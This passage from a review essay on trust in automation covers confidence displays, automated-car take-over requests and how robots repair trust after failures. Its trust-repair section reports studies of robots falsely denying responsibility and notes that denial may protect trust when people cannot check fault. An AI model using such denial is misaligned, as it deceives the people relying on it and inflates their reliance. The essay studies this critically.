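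This is close to what a designer should want, because people used the aid better without liking it more. But the visible calculation helped people use correct advice and did not help them catch wrong advice. When people saw less information, those with the 65% aid used its correct advice less than those with the 90% aid did, and showing the calculation removed that difference. Participants who could see the calculation rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stopped examining the calculation closely once the aid had a good record.

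Tatasciore and colleagues found the same imbalance when they varied how much of the calculation students could see. More detail raised acceptance of correct advice from about 86% to 91%, but rejection of wrong advice stayed at about 73%. In both experiments, showing the calculation reduced under-reliance but did not change over-reliance.

Designers can also explain how an aid reaches its recommendations before the task begins. In an earlier study with Caskade, participants had learned the navigation rule of turning right and passing behind the other ship. The aid considered only safety and efficiency, and it sometimes recommended a left turn, which participants often refused. For a new experiment with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues added the rule to the aid's calculation and told the students about the change. Students complied with 61% of the correct left-turn recommendations, compared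 with 48% in the earlier study. They were also more selective, complying with 68% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 85% before.

These students faced a small goal conflict as well as uncertainty. When an aid's advice breaks the rule a navigator has learned to follow, the navigator has reason to suspect that the aid has a different goal. Information about the aid's criteria addresses that suspicion, but a confidence figure of 90% would not remove it, because the aid could be 90% sure of the best turn by its own criteria.

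The evidence for this benefit is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The study compared students who received the explanation with different people in a previous study, rather than randomly assigning students to receive it or not. The algorithm changed along with the instructions, so students may have complied more because the advice was better. The paper is also inconsistent about its results. Its introduction puts compliance with left-turn advice in the earlier study at 63%. If that figure measures the same thing, compliance did not increase. The paper also reports safer manoeuvres after the first experiment, but concludes in the general discussion that safety did not improve.

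### Which probability to disclose

An aid that raises alarms has several accuracy figures, which can differ greatly. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, then out of 10,000 bags, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 that contain a threat and 495 of the 9,900 that are harmless. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. An officer who took "95% accurate" to mean that an alarm is almost certainly real would trust the alarms too much.

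Du and colleagues compared three kinds of figure that a designer might disclose:

- The overall success rate is the share of all cases that the aid gets right.
- The predictive values are the chance that an alarm is real, hits / (hits + false alarms), and the chance that silence means safety, correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses).
- The hit and correct-rejection rates are the share of threats that set off the alarm, hits / (hits + misses), and the share of safe cases that leave it silent, correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms).

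An operator needs to know how likely a threat is when the alarm sounds or stays silent, and the predictive values give this directly. To work it out from the hit rate, the operator must also know how often threats occur and apply Bayes' rule, which people find difficult.

In the experiment, 60 participants used a joystick to keep a swarm of simulated drones steady while watching for people in the drones' photographs. An automated detector gave a "Danger" alert when it found someone. To check the photographs themselves, participants had to stop steering. Each participant worked with two detectors, one right 74% of the time and the other 90%, and received the same kind of figure throughout.

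| Figure disclosed | Silences accepted without checking (74% / 90% detector) | Average score out of 15 (74% / 90% detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Overall success rate | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

People who received the hit and correct-rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than either of the other groups. They detected threats just as well, but they checked photographs unnecessarily and steered worse as a result. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect of the choice of figure.

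Du and colleagues argue that if a detector's silences are 97% correct, operators should rely on 97% of them. This benchmark is doubtful because all silences look alike. The operator can't tell which three in a hundred to check, so the best policy is to check all of them or none, depending on how much time or effort a check takes. The total scores are better evidence, and they favour giving operators the predictive values or the overall rate rather than the hit rates. But every participant received some figure, so the experiment can't establish whether disclosing the detector's accuracy is better than withholding it.

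Disclosing a system's false-alarm rate can also raise trust, even when the rate is high. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who knew the false-alarm rate of a target-recognition system trusted it more than people who did not, and their trust was no lower when the rate was high than when it was low. The system was equally reliable overall in both conditions, so equal trust may have been appropriate. But people may also have trusted the system more simply because they valued the openness.

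### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the source of the confidence figure. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots used an aid built on a working neural network, while in most of the other experiments the researchers decided in advance when the aid would be wrong and what confidence it would display. This let them control how accurate the figure was. Tatasciore and colleagues made it accurate, Pharmer and colleagues compressed it, and Kox and colleagues gave participants no means of checking it. A real aid has to estimate its own accuracy, and its estimates may be worst in situations its designers did not foresee.

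Few experiments on stated confidence include a condition with random estimates, which is useful because it can separate the value of the information from the effect of displaying a number. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) included one, comparing robots that gave informed estimates of their own ability, random estimates or none. Teams failed significantly less often with informed estimates than with none.

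People also need to know what a stated probability refers to. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots redirect aircraft from a simulated ground station, using a planner that recommended airports. In some scenarios the planner also stated the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt. For some aircraft, even the best available airport had only a 40% to 65% chance. Pilots who saw these low figures looked for alternatives about three quarters of the time, compared with less than 40% of the time when the stated chance was high, although the planner had calculated that there was no better airport. The low figure described a dangerous situation, but the pilots seem to have taken it partly as a sign of poor advice.

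In the same experiment, each pilot had six aircraft to land under time pressure, so every check used up limited time. When the planner gave no probabilities, pilots checked the information behind its recommendations in more than 60% of cases. With probabilities, they did so in 28% to 44%. Trust rose as the planner gave more information. The study's summary also reports more agreement with the planner, but the statistical test found no significant effect of transparency on agreement. Checking less saves time, and it did no harm here because the scenarios contained no better option than the one the planner recommended. If the planner were faulty, checking less could lead a pilot to land at the wrong airport.

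Confidence information is most useful when people can use the time it saves for something else. Participants in Du and colleagues' study could do this, and their steering improved. Tatasciore and colleagues gave students a single task with up to 25 seconds for each mission, so a student who skipped a check gained only an earlier start on the next mission.

Format matters less consistently. In two studies by Bartlett and McCarley that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid expressed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1 or as a percentage, but no format improved how people used it. But in a combat-identification study by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, which Du and colleagues review, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability appeared as a random mesh instead of a pie chart,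 and when it was combined with the identification instead of shown separately. These formats are all fixed displays, and a chat assistant that expresses doubt in conversation raises further questions about wording.

The studies may disagree mainly because researchers chose to measure different outcomes. Kox and colleagues measured only trust and found a benefit. Gegoff and colleagues found better decisions with unchanged trust, as Du and colleagues did when they varied the kind of figure. The two outcomes are only loosely connected. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, students' trust and compliance had a correlation of 0.45, so trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in compliance. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which changes in an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence on it.

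### Using confidence to decide who decides

In most of these experiments, people have to turn a confidence figure into a choice, and they often do it badly. The figure could instead determine who makes the decision. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied this approach in fact-checking, where participants judged claims with the help of AI predictions. Participants responded too little to the predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and partly because they underestimated the AI's.

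The best policy they found was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. This is the strategy from the constructed example, except that nobody has to be persuaded to follow the aid when it is confident. Showing people the prediction on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the work.

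Such a division removes the person's chance to catch the aid's confident mistakes. In the constructed example, the aid is wrong on 5% of its sure cases, and under automation all of those errors go through. That is acceptable if people would have overruled more good advice than bad, as the fact-checking results suggest. But with no one checking the sure cases, the accuracy of the confidence signal matters much more.

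## Automated cars that hand control back to the driver

An automated car drives itself until it reaches a limit and then signals the driver to take over. Fact-checking can divide work in a similar way, with a machine handling the high-confidence cases and a person handling the doubtful ones, because the claims can wait. The driver, however, has to deal with the doubtful case at motorway speed and may have lost track of the road by then. Auto-GCAS does the opposite, taking control from a pilot who has lost track of the ground.

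A take-over request is a signal, usually a sound and a message on a display, for the driver to resume control. The car issues it when approaching conditions it was not designed for, such as the end of a motorway. A malfunction is a sudden error in conditions the car was designed for. Some malfunctions trigger a warning or an automatic stop. In a silent failure, the car misses a hazard, gives no warning and drives on.

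Whether drivers may look away from the road depends on the level of automation. At level 2 on the scale engineers use, the driver must watch the road at all times. At level 3, the driver may do something else but must respond to a request to take back control. Most of the simulator experiments below imitate level 3 or something close to it, while the road studies concern level 2, so results from one group do not transfer directly to the other.

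### Trust during a first drive in a simulator

Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020), in *The More You Know*, ran two simulator studies of how trust changes when people first use an automated car. In the first, 31 people with an average age of 24 sat in a mock-up car on a simulated motorway. The car drove and overtook by itself while they played Tetris on a tablet. A high score could win a prize, but an accident or traffic violation would set the score to zero. After each of seven overtaking manoeuvres, the simulation paused and participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

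All 31 people received one take-over request early on and another near the end. Between the two requests, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them. It signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Among the other 15, whose car worked throughout the main drive, trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the last manoeuvre.

The second study had 47 participants, and the car issued no take-over requests. About half the participants learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could disrupt the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also received detailed instructions about the stop and experienced one during practice. The rest knew only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. Roughly half of each group had a malfunction during the drive.

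| Event | Participants | Trust before | Trust just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First take-over request (study 1) | 31 | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction (study 1) | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second take-over request (study 1) | 31 | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Malfunction without advance information (study 2) | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction with advance information (study 2) | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

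Trust recovered quickly after the first request and after the malfunctions, but it kept falling after the second. The study ended soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether trust would have recovered. Drivers may see one request as a normal handover but take a second as a sign that interruptions will continue.

Participants answered a longer questionnaire right after the malfunction, which Kraus and colleagues suspect made them more critical. The questionnaire can't explain the whole drop in trust, because trust fell by only 0.11 at the same point among people whose car had not malfunctioned.

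### What advance information changed

Before the main drive, drivers who had been told about the car's weaknesses trusted it about as much as those who had not. Their average trust scores were 5.19 and 5.33, a difference that could easily be chance. The informed drivers' trust did not fall significantly after the malfunction.

The explanation probably mattered more than the practice stop. Everyone in the first study had also experienced a malfunction during practice, without being told the cause, and trust still fell when another occurred. This comparison is rough because it involves two studies. The informed and uninformed groups in the second study were also very small, and the researchers tested each group's change separately, not whether the two changes differed.

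The benefit was also brief. By the end of the drive, trust among people who had experienced a malfunction was 5.90 with advance information and 5.96 without it. The information prevented a dip of about half a point, but people who went without it recovered that trust by the next rating. The dip could still matter if it led a driver to switch the system off, but the studies did not measure any behaviour that would show this.

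Kraus and colleagues explain their results with a feedback loop. Advertising, manuals and instructions create expectations before the first drive. During the drive, people compare those expectations with what the car does and displays. They revise their beliefs about its reliability, predictability and competence, and their trust changes as a result. They then judge the next event starting from this revised trust. Personality and existing attitudes affect how people interpret what they see.

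On this account, a failure lowers trust to the extent that it is worse than expected, and advance information works by changing what people expect. The model extends the loop that Lee and See described by adding a stage before first use. In the two studies, 22 of 24 correlations between these beliefs and trust were significant. But participants rated both at about the same time, so the correlations can't show that beliefs caused the changes in trust.

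The studies also do not show that trust ended up calibrated. In both, people whose car had malfunctioned finished with about as much trust as people whose car had not. That much trust may be appropriate if every malfunction ends in a safe stop, but it would be overtrust if the next malfunction came without a warning.

### Displays that show when the car is unsure

Advance information describes the car in general, but drivers also need to know where on the road the automation may be unreliable. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a driving simulator to test a display that showed a schematic uncertain face in unclear situations. Drivers did other tasks while the car drove. When the automation failed, drivers who were shown the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also understood the situation better, knew more about the car's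 fallibility and trusted it more.

In another experiment from 2013, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers the car's competence as a row of seven bars. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer but still took control faster. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* that these drivers also trusted the car less than drivers without the bars. Trust moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, although take-overs improved in both.

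Kunze and colleagues examined how such a display changes behaviour. Their 34 participants searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated car drove for 20 minutes through varying fog. For half of them, the dashboard showed a heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell, and the screen flashed red with each increase. Near the end, in the thickest fog, a stopped vehicle appeared ahead. A take-over request sounded seven seconds before the car would have hit it, which is about 220 metres at 70 miles per hour.

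Drivers with the heartbeat display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, did less of the tablet task and looked at the road more. Drivers without the display saw the same fog, but their trust did not change with visibility. At the closest moment of the take-over, drivers with the display were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for those without it. Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply. Their first reaction was not significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from knowing more about the traffic when the take-over request sounded.

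The display had drawbacks. Drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the request, reported more effort and completed less of the tablet task even in clear conditions. This is a small conflict of goals, because automation is supposed to free the driver for other things. Because the failure came when the display showed maximum uncertainty, the experiment can't show how drivers would cope if the car failed while the displayed heartbeat was slow.

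### Failures without a warning

An uncertainty display depends on the car detecting that conditions are poor. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice what the car has missed. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six such failures in a motion simulator of a level 2 car. One display drew boxes around detected objects, another drew the planned path, a third showed both, and a control group saw neither. When the car failed, the hazard could lack a box, or the planned path could run straight through it.

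Compared with no display, showing boxes raised drivers' rated awareness of the situation by 0.6 points on a scale up to 7. Showing the planned path had no significant effect on awareness but raised trust by 16 points, where the average rating was 46. Showing both raised trust by 21 points, but awareness was lower than with boxes alone.

The drivers gave these ratings immediately after silent failures, so they reported higher trust in a car that had just missed a hazard. That trust may partly reflect gratitude for a display that made the failure visible. Drivers took over in time in about 86% of events, and none of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether they did. Drivers with better awareness succeeded more often, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the displays help indirectly by improving awareness. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a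 moderate direct effect.

### Apologising after the mistake

A system that detects its own error can also apologise to try to repair trust. In *What Makes an Apology More Effective?*, a study for Toyota, Lu, Konishi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,074 American adults online, asking them to imagine that their usual navigation system had made a mistake and then apologised for it. The apology appeared as text, either alone or with a sad emoji or a sad cartoon car.

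After the apology, people's trust was lower than their general trust in their navigation system. On a 100-point scale, it was 20 points lower for an unexplained five-minute detour, 24 points lower when wrong traffic information made them late for work, and 31 points lower when the system stranded them in the mountains. The form of the apology made no significant difference. Because everyone saw an apology, the survey can't show whether apologising restored any trust.

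Some participants disliked the idea of a car expressing regret. One wanted the system simply to correct the arrival time, and another said that a sad car was especially annoying when it couldn't help them find the way.

The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank information given before, during and after a failure. But only displays used during the drive improved take-overs. Advance information briefly protected trust and may help drivers understand a live display, though Kraus and colleagues did not test the two together. An apology after a failure comes too late to improve the take-over.

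### What happens on public roads

Production cars display some of what they detect. Tesla's central screen shows nearby traffic and lane markings, and Waymo's driverless taxis show passengers a similar picture with the planned route. Most of the evidence on whether such displays help is about people's impressions. Colley and colleagues ran a three-day online study with 74 people, using software that adjusted a car's display to improve each person's ratings. The adjustments increased trust and perceived safety. But the software was designed to raise trust regardless of how capable the car was, contrary to Lee and See's advice.

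Colley and colleagues also cite studies in real vehicles in which showing detected objects and the planned path improved usefulness and user experience. It is unclear from their description whether people watched the road more or took over at better moments.

Road studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, measured attention directly but did not compare such displays. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 29 people drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often when the car's level 2 system was on. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system.

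IIHS vice president Jessica Jermakian said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* in June 2026 that the institute sees no safety benefit in its data from technology such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The data therefore provide no evidence of a benefit that might make the extra distraction acceptable.

Missing warnings are also a problem on real roads. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that a US regulator is investigating 3.2 million Teslas after crashes in which the self-driving feature failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. Drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study also faced fog, but they always received a request to take over.

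Giving drivers information in advance has had mixed results outside the simulator. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving after regulators and car experts complained that the name was misleading. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, an IIHS survey of about 600 owners of Cadillac, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla cars, found that warnings had not stopped many of them from treating their cars as self-driving. Kraus and colleagues' model also predicts that months of uneventful driving will raise trust, which would work against an instruction the driver heard only once.

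### Do reassuring displays make drivers less attentive?

A display that makes the car look competent might encourage drivers to stop watching the road, and the simulator results make this plausible. Kunze and colleagues found that people who trusted the car more did more of the tablet task and checked the road less often. Wang and colleagues found that displaying the planned path raised trust but did not significantly increase awareness.

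But the heartbeat display drew attention back to the road when visibility fell. The objection therefore applies mainly to displays that look equally reassuring in good and bad conditions. No road study described here tests that distinction.

A car can also monitor drivers instead of relying on a display to keep them attentive. In the second IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. The car measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel and issued warnings that escalated if the driver did not respond. Over about 12,000 miles with the system on, drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

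Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalations fell by 64% because drivers had learned to respond quickly. Around the alerts, drivers also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often. They had learned to answer the reminders by nudging the wheel rather than watching the road. Tesla has since added a camera that checks where the driver is looking, so the result may not hold for newer cars.

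Shared control may work better than reminders. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Some of their cars kept lane centring on when the driver steered slightly, while others switched it off. Owners of cars that kept it on were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Each group included one brand that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, which makes the comparison fairer. But the owners reported their own behaviour, and more careful drivers may have chosen certain brands.

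## Robots that fail repeatedly and try to win trust back

A driver who shares the steering can correct a car's small mistakes as they happen, but someone working beside a robot often discovers a mistake only afterwards, when the wrong box has arrived or a piece is still lying on the table. The robot may also fail several more times that day. Designers can't prevent every failure, so they also decide how the robot responds when it fails.

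### What a robot can do after an error

Experimenters have tried six main responses:

| Response | Sample | Belief it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | That the person's trouble does not matter to the robot |
| Explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." | That the failure had no clear cause and could recur anywhere |
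| Promise | "I promise to be a better guide next time." | That the next attempt will go the same way |
| Denial | "This wasn't my fault. The game must be broken." | That the robot caused the failure |
| Compensation | "I will add some of my points to the team score." | That the person will have to bear the loss |
| Correction | The robot grips the piece again and places it | That the robot cannot finish the job |

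The apology and promise come from evacuation experiments in Alan Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. The explanation was written for a hospital delivery robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025). The denial and compensation message were written for a game in *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023). The correction comes from a puzzle task in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026).

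### The pooled result

Trust can recover after an error without an apology, as it did among the drivers in Kraus and colleagues' simulator. Experiments on trust repair therefore need a group that receives no repair attempt, so that natural recovery is not mistaken for an effect of the apology. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 studies that made this comparison, with 3,763 participants. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

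An effect this small can be significant because the pooled sample is large. If all 3,763 people had taken part in one experiment, half with a repair and half without, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations would have been significant. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, that is less than a tenth of a point.

A small average can also hide repairs that work in some settings and backfire in others. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. Nagy lists one more study, in which apologising damaged trust. Nagy also lists three studies in which explanations helped and eight in which they did not, including one study with mixed results that appears on both lists. The meta-analysis nevertheless ranked explanations among the best repairs. Counting studies can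 mislead because a small experiment may miss a real effect.

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, suggest that repair strategies have mixed results because repair is a form of persuasion. An explanation persuades by its content, so it works only if the person has the time and motivation to think about it. An apology gives people little to think about and can work on someone who is busy, but its effect should fade sooner. Their model predicts that repetition will strengthen explanations and weaken apologies. They also note that experimenters measured trust at different delays after the repair, and most did not measure it before the failure.

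### After the second and third failure

In *Three Strikes and You are Out*, Esterwood and Robert had 240 participants work with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully repaired trust by the third mistake, according to Wadley (2023) in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*.

Fully restoring trust may be the wrong goal, because someone who has seen a robot fail three times has evidence that it is unreliable. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be a good one that succeeds 95% of the time or a poor one that succeeds 60% of the time. Before seeing it work, a person should expect a success rate of about 78%. After one failure, the chance that it is a good robot is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%, and the expected success rate drops to 64%. A second failure lowers that rate only slightly further,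 to just over 60%. An apology should not change these figures if both kinds of robot would make it.

People's trust seems to follow a similar pattern. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise*, ran an online study of a robot whose speech and body language repeatedly gave conflicting information. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, the first failure reduced trust more sharply than later ones did.

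Nesset and colleagues also compared different kinds of apology, some of which included a warning or a promise. Trust was significantly lower after the robot broke a promise than after it gave a general apology. Promises can work better when the person has not yet seen one broken. In an experiment by Karli and colleagues, cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues, a promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation of the failure did. A designer who has not fixed the fault should therefore leave the promise out, because it raises expectations that the robot will probably not meet.

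In Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment, a successful delivery restored trust more often than any message did. The researchers analysed data from 16 people, who each completed 60 trials in a simulated hospital. In each trial, the participant either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control. Robots working alone succeeded 75% of the time, and after every failure the robot gave one of four kinds of message. From the participants' choices, the researchers estimated how often trust moved between a high and a low state:

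| Event | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

A successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message, the long explanation. Long explanations described in detail what caused the failure and what staff were doing about it, so they may have worked better than other messages because people learned the problem was being fixed. These estimates are rough because they come from few people. Every failure was also followed by a message, so the experiment can't show whether any of the messages was better than no message.

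Trust can also grow while a robot keeps failing. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. They also describe professional dancers who came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its patterns. Both results fit the older finding that people can work around a fault they know about.

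### Compensation and denial

Participants in Nagy's experiment played seven rounds of an online game with a robot teammate called Pepper, searching a maze for coins that could earn the team a bonus. Pepper contributed coins in the first three rounds. In the last four, it found no coins in one version of the game and kept its coins for itself in another. After each of these four rounds, Pepper apologised, explained, denied responsibility, offered compensation or stayed silent. Harm done by choice may be harder to repair than harm done by error. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored all aspects of perceived trustworthiness, but explaining a choice restored only perceived ability.

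The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale from the 116 people whose Pepper found no coins:

| Pepper's response | Trust in its performance | Trust in its morality | Willingness to work with it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 4.04 | 4.68 | 5.05 |
| Silence | 3.75 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Denial | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Apology | 3.29 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| Explanation | 3.05 | 3.83 | 2.92 |

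When Nagy combined the data from both versions of the game, participants trusted Pepper's performance significantly more after compensation than after an apology or an explanation, but not significantly more than after silence. They also rated Pepper as less honest when it apologised than when it stayed silent. Nagy suggests that people may have heard the messages as "empty words", because Pepper's behaviour never improved. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), the journal article on the experiment, also concludes that compensation was the most effective repair.

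However, participants whose Pepper found no coins never received the compensation. Its messages offered extra coins or points, but it contributed nothing in any later round. People were therefore responding to an offer that the robot repeatedly failed to honour, which is hard to reconcile with Nesset and colleagues' result on broken promises. They may have responded well because the offer acknowledged exactly what they had lost. The type of response the robot gave had no significant effect on whether participants shared their own coins with the team, so the higher ratings did not lead to more cooperation.

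The evidence on denial is mixed. After failures of competence, Nagy's participants felt more discomfort with a Pepper robot that denied responsibility than with one that offered compensation. In a later study, *Would You Trust Me Now* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a game with a robot that broke a promise. They were more likely to retaliate when the broken promise seemed to be a failure of integrity and the robot denied it. But in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denial repaired trust, as did a justification and a promise.

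Denial may protect trust when the person can't check who was at fault. Pepper's teammates could see that its score was zero, whereas in Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment, the robot could blame incorrect room information or an absent recipient, and participants couldn't check.

### When the robot notices its own failure

A robot can respond to a failure only if it detects one. Tabatabaei and colleagues studied the effect of this awareness in a laboratory where 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. In a tangram, seven flat pieces fill an outline. The robot placed four of the pieces and the person placed three. It worked properly in the first puzzle, and the experimenters programmed it to fail once in the second, fourth and sixth. They used three types of failure:

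- Freezing: the robot stopped for 15 seconds while holding a piece, then carried on.
- Planning: it put a small triangle where the parallelogram belonged.
- Grasping: it did not close its gripper fully, but kept moving as if it held the piece.

Eighteen participants saw the same type of failure three times, and the other 36 saw each type once. The robot showed every participant three levels of awareness, one after each failure. With no awareness, it carried on without comment. With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. With full awareness, it named the fault and apologised, and after planning and grasping failures it also corrected the fault itself.

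On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 6.66 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure, and it stayed near that level through the next two failures. After planning and grasping failures, people trusted the robot significantly more when it showed partial or full awareness than when it showed none, but the two levels did not differ significantly. After freezing, awareness had no significant effect. Some participants had thought the robot was pausing to process, and an apology may have drawn attention to a problem they had not noticed.

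The experiment can't show which part of the response helped. With full awareness, the robot gave an explanation, an apology and, for two types of failure, a correction. With partial awareness, it gave a vague acknowledgement, an apology and a request for help. Both levels included an apology, so the benefit could have come from the apology, the acknowledgement or both.

The participants' comments suggest that acknowledging mistakes is useful in practice. When the robot ignored its mistake, some participants did not know whether to step in. One person who saw a misplaced piece concluded that they had misread the puzzle. When the robot showed partial awareness, some people liked being asked to help, while others thought a robot that noticed a mistake should fix it.

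An experiment by Lane and colleagues, which Tabatabaei and colleagues describe, provides better evidence that correcting mistakes restores trust. Robots that fixed their mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval or did not react. Some of this extra trust is deserved, because a robot that notices an empty gripper and tries again will finish more of its work.

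The evidence that mixed failures do more damage than repeats of the same failure is weaker than the abstract of the tangram study suggests. The difference in trust was not significant (p = 0.36). Participants who saw mixed failures rated the robot as less intelligent, but only after the second failure, and that difference was barely significant. The idea is still plausible, because people can attribute a recurring failure to one faulty part and learn to expect it. With only 18 people in the same-failure group, six for each type of failure, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

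### Apologising at the moment of decision

One question for robots that guide people out of buildings is when to apologise for a mistake. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found that a single failure by a guide robot significantly reduced trust. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) then tested ways to repair trust in a simulated office, where a robot made a mistake while leading the participant to a meeting room. An emergency followed, and the same robot offered to show the way to an exit.

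In *When Should a Robot Apologize*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) report on a robot that apologized or made a promise either immediately after its mistake or during the emergency, just before participants decided whether to follow it. 40% followed the robot after an immediate message, compared with 79% after a message during the emergency. Greetings and other innocuous remarks did not repair trust, so hearing the robot speak does not by itself explain the effect.

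Nagy cites de Graaf and Liefooghe for the opposite view, that apologies work better shortly after the violation. The two findings may be compatible if apologies work best close to the person's next decision. In many laboratory tasks, participants rate the robot or choose again soon after the failure, so a prompt apology is also close to the decision. In the evacuation, other events came between the early apology and the choice of exit.

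Nayyar and Wagner's own experiment partly supports this explanation. The delayed repair again worked better, and *When Should a Robot Apologize* reports that attention strongly influenced whether participants followed the robot. Some people may have missed the early apology or forgotten it by the time they had to choose. Without an emergency, participants' choices looked random.

Robinette and colleagues used artificial smoke and a fire alarm to simulate an emergency in a real building (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly minutes earlier. This result is more worrying than that of the computer simulation, in which many people had stopped following a robot after one mistake. An apology could only have encouraged the participants in the building further.

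### When repairing trust is a mistake

Whether a designer should try to restore trust depends on what the failure revealed about the robot's reliability. If a person overreacts to a rare error, the robot can show its overall record. If staff have fixed the cause, it can report the repair. But if the robot has become less reliable and nobody has fixed it, the person is right to trust it less, and the robot should help them rely on it less, for example by asking them to check its next few deliveries.

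In the timing experiment, apologizing later nearly doubled the share of people who followed the robot but did not improve its navigation, which shows that trust repair can increase reliance without justification. If the robot had still been unable to find its way, more people would have followed it in the wrong direction.

We can calculate from Mangalindan and colleagues' scoring system when relying on their robots was justified. Participants gained 50 points when a robot delivered successfully by itself, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, so steering was better. The two options would have been equal if the robot had succeeded about 87% of the time.

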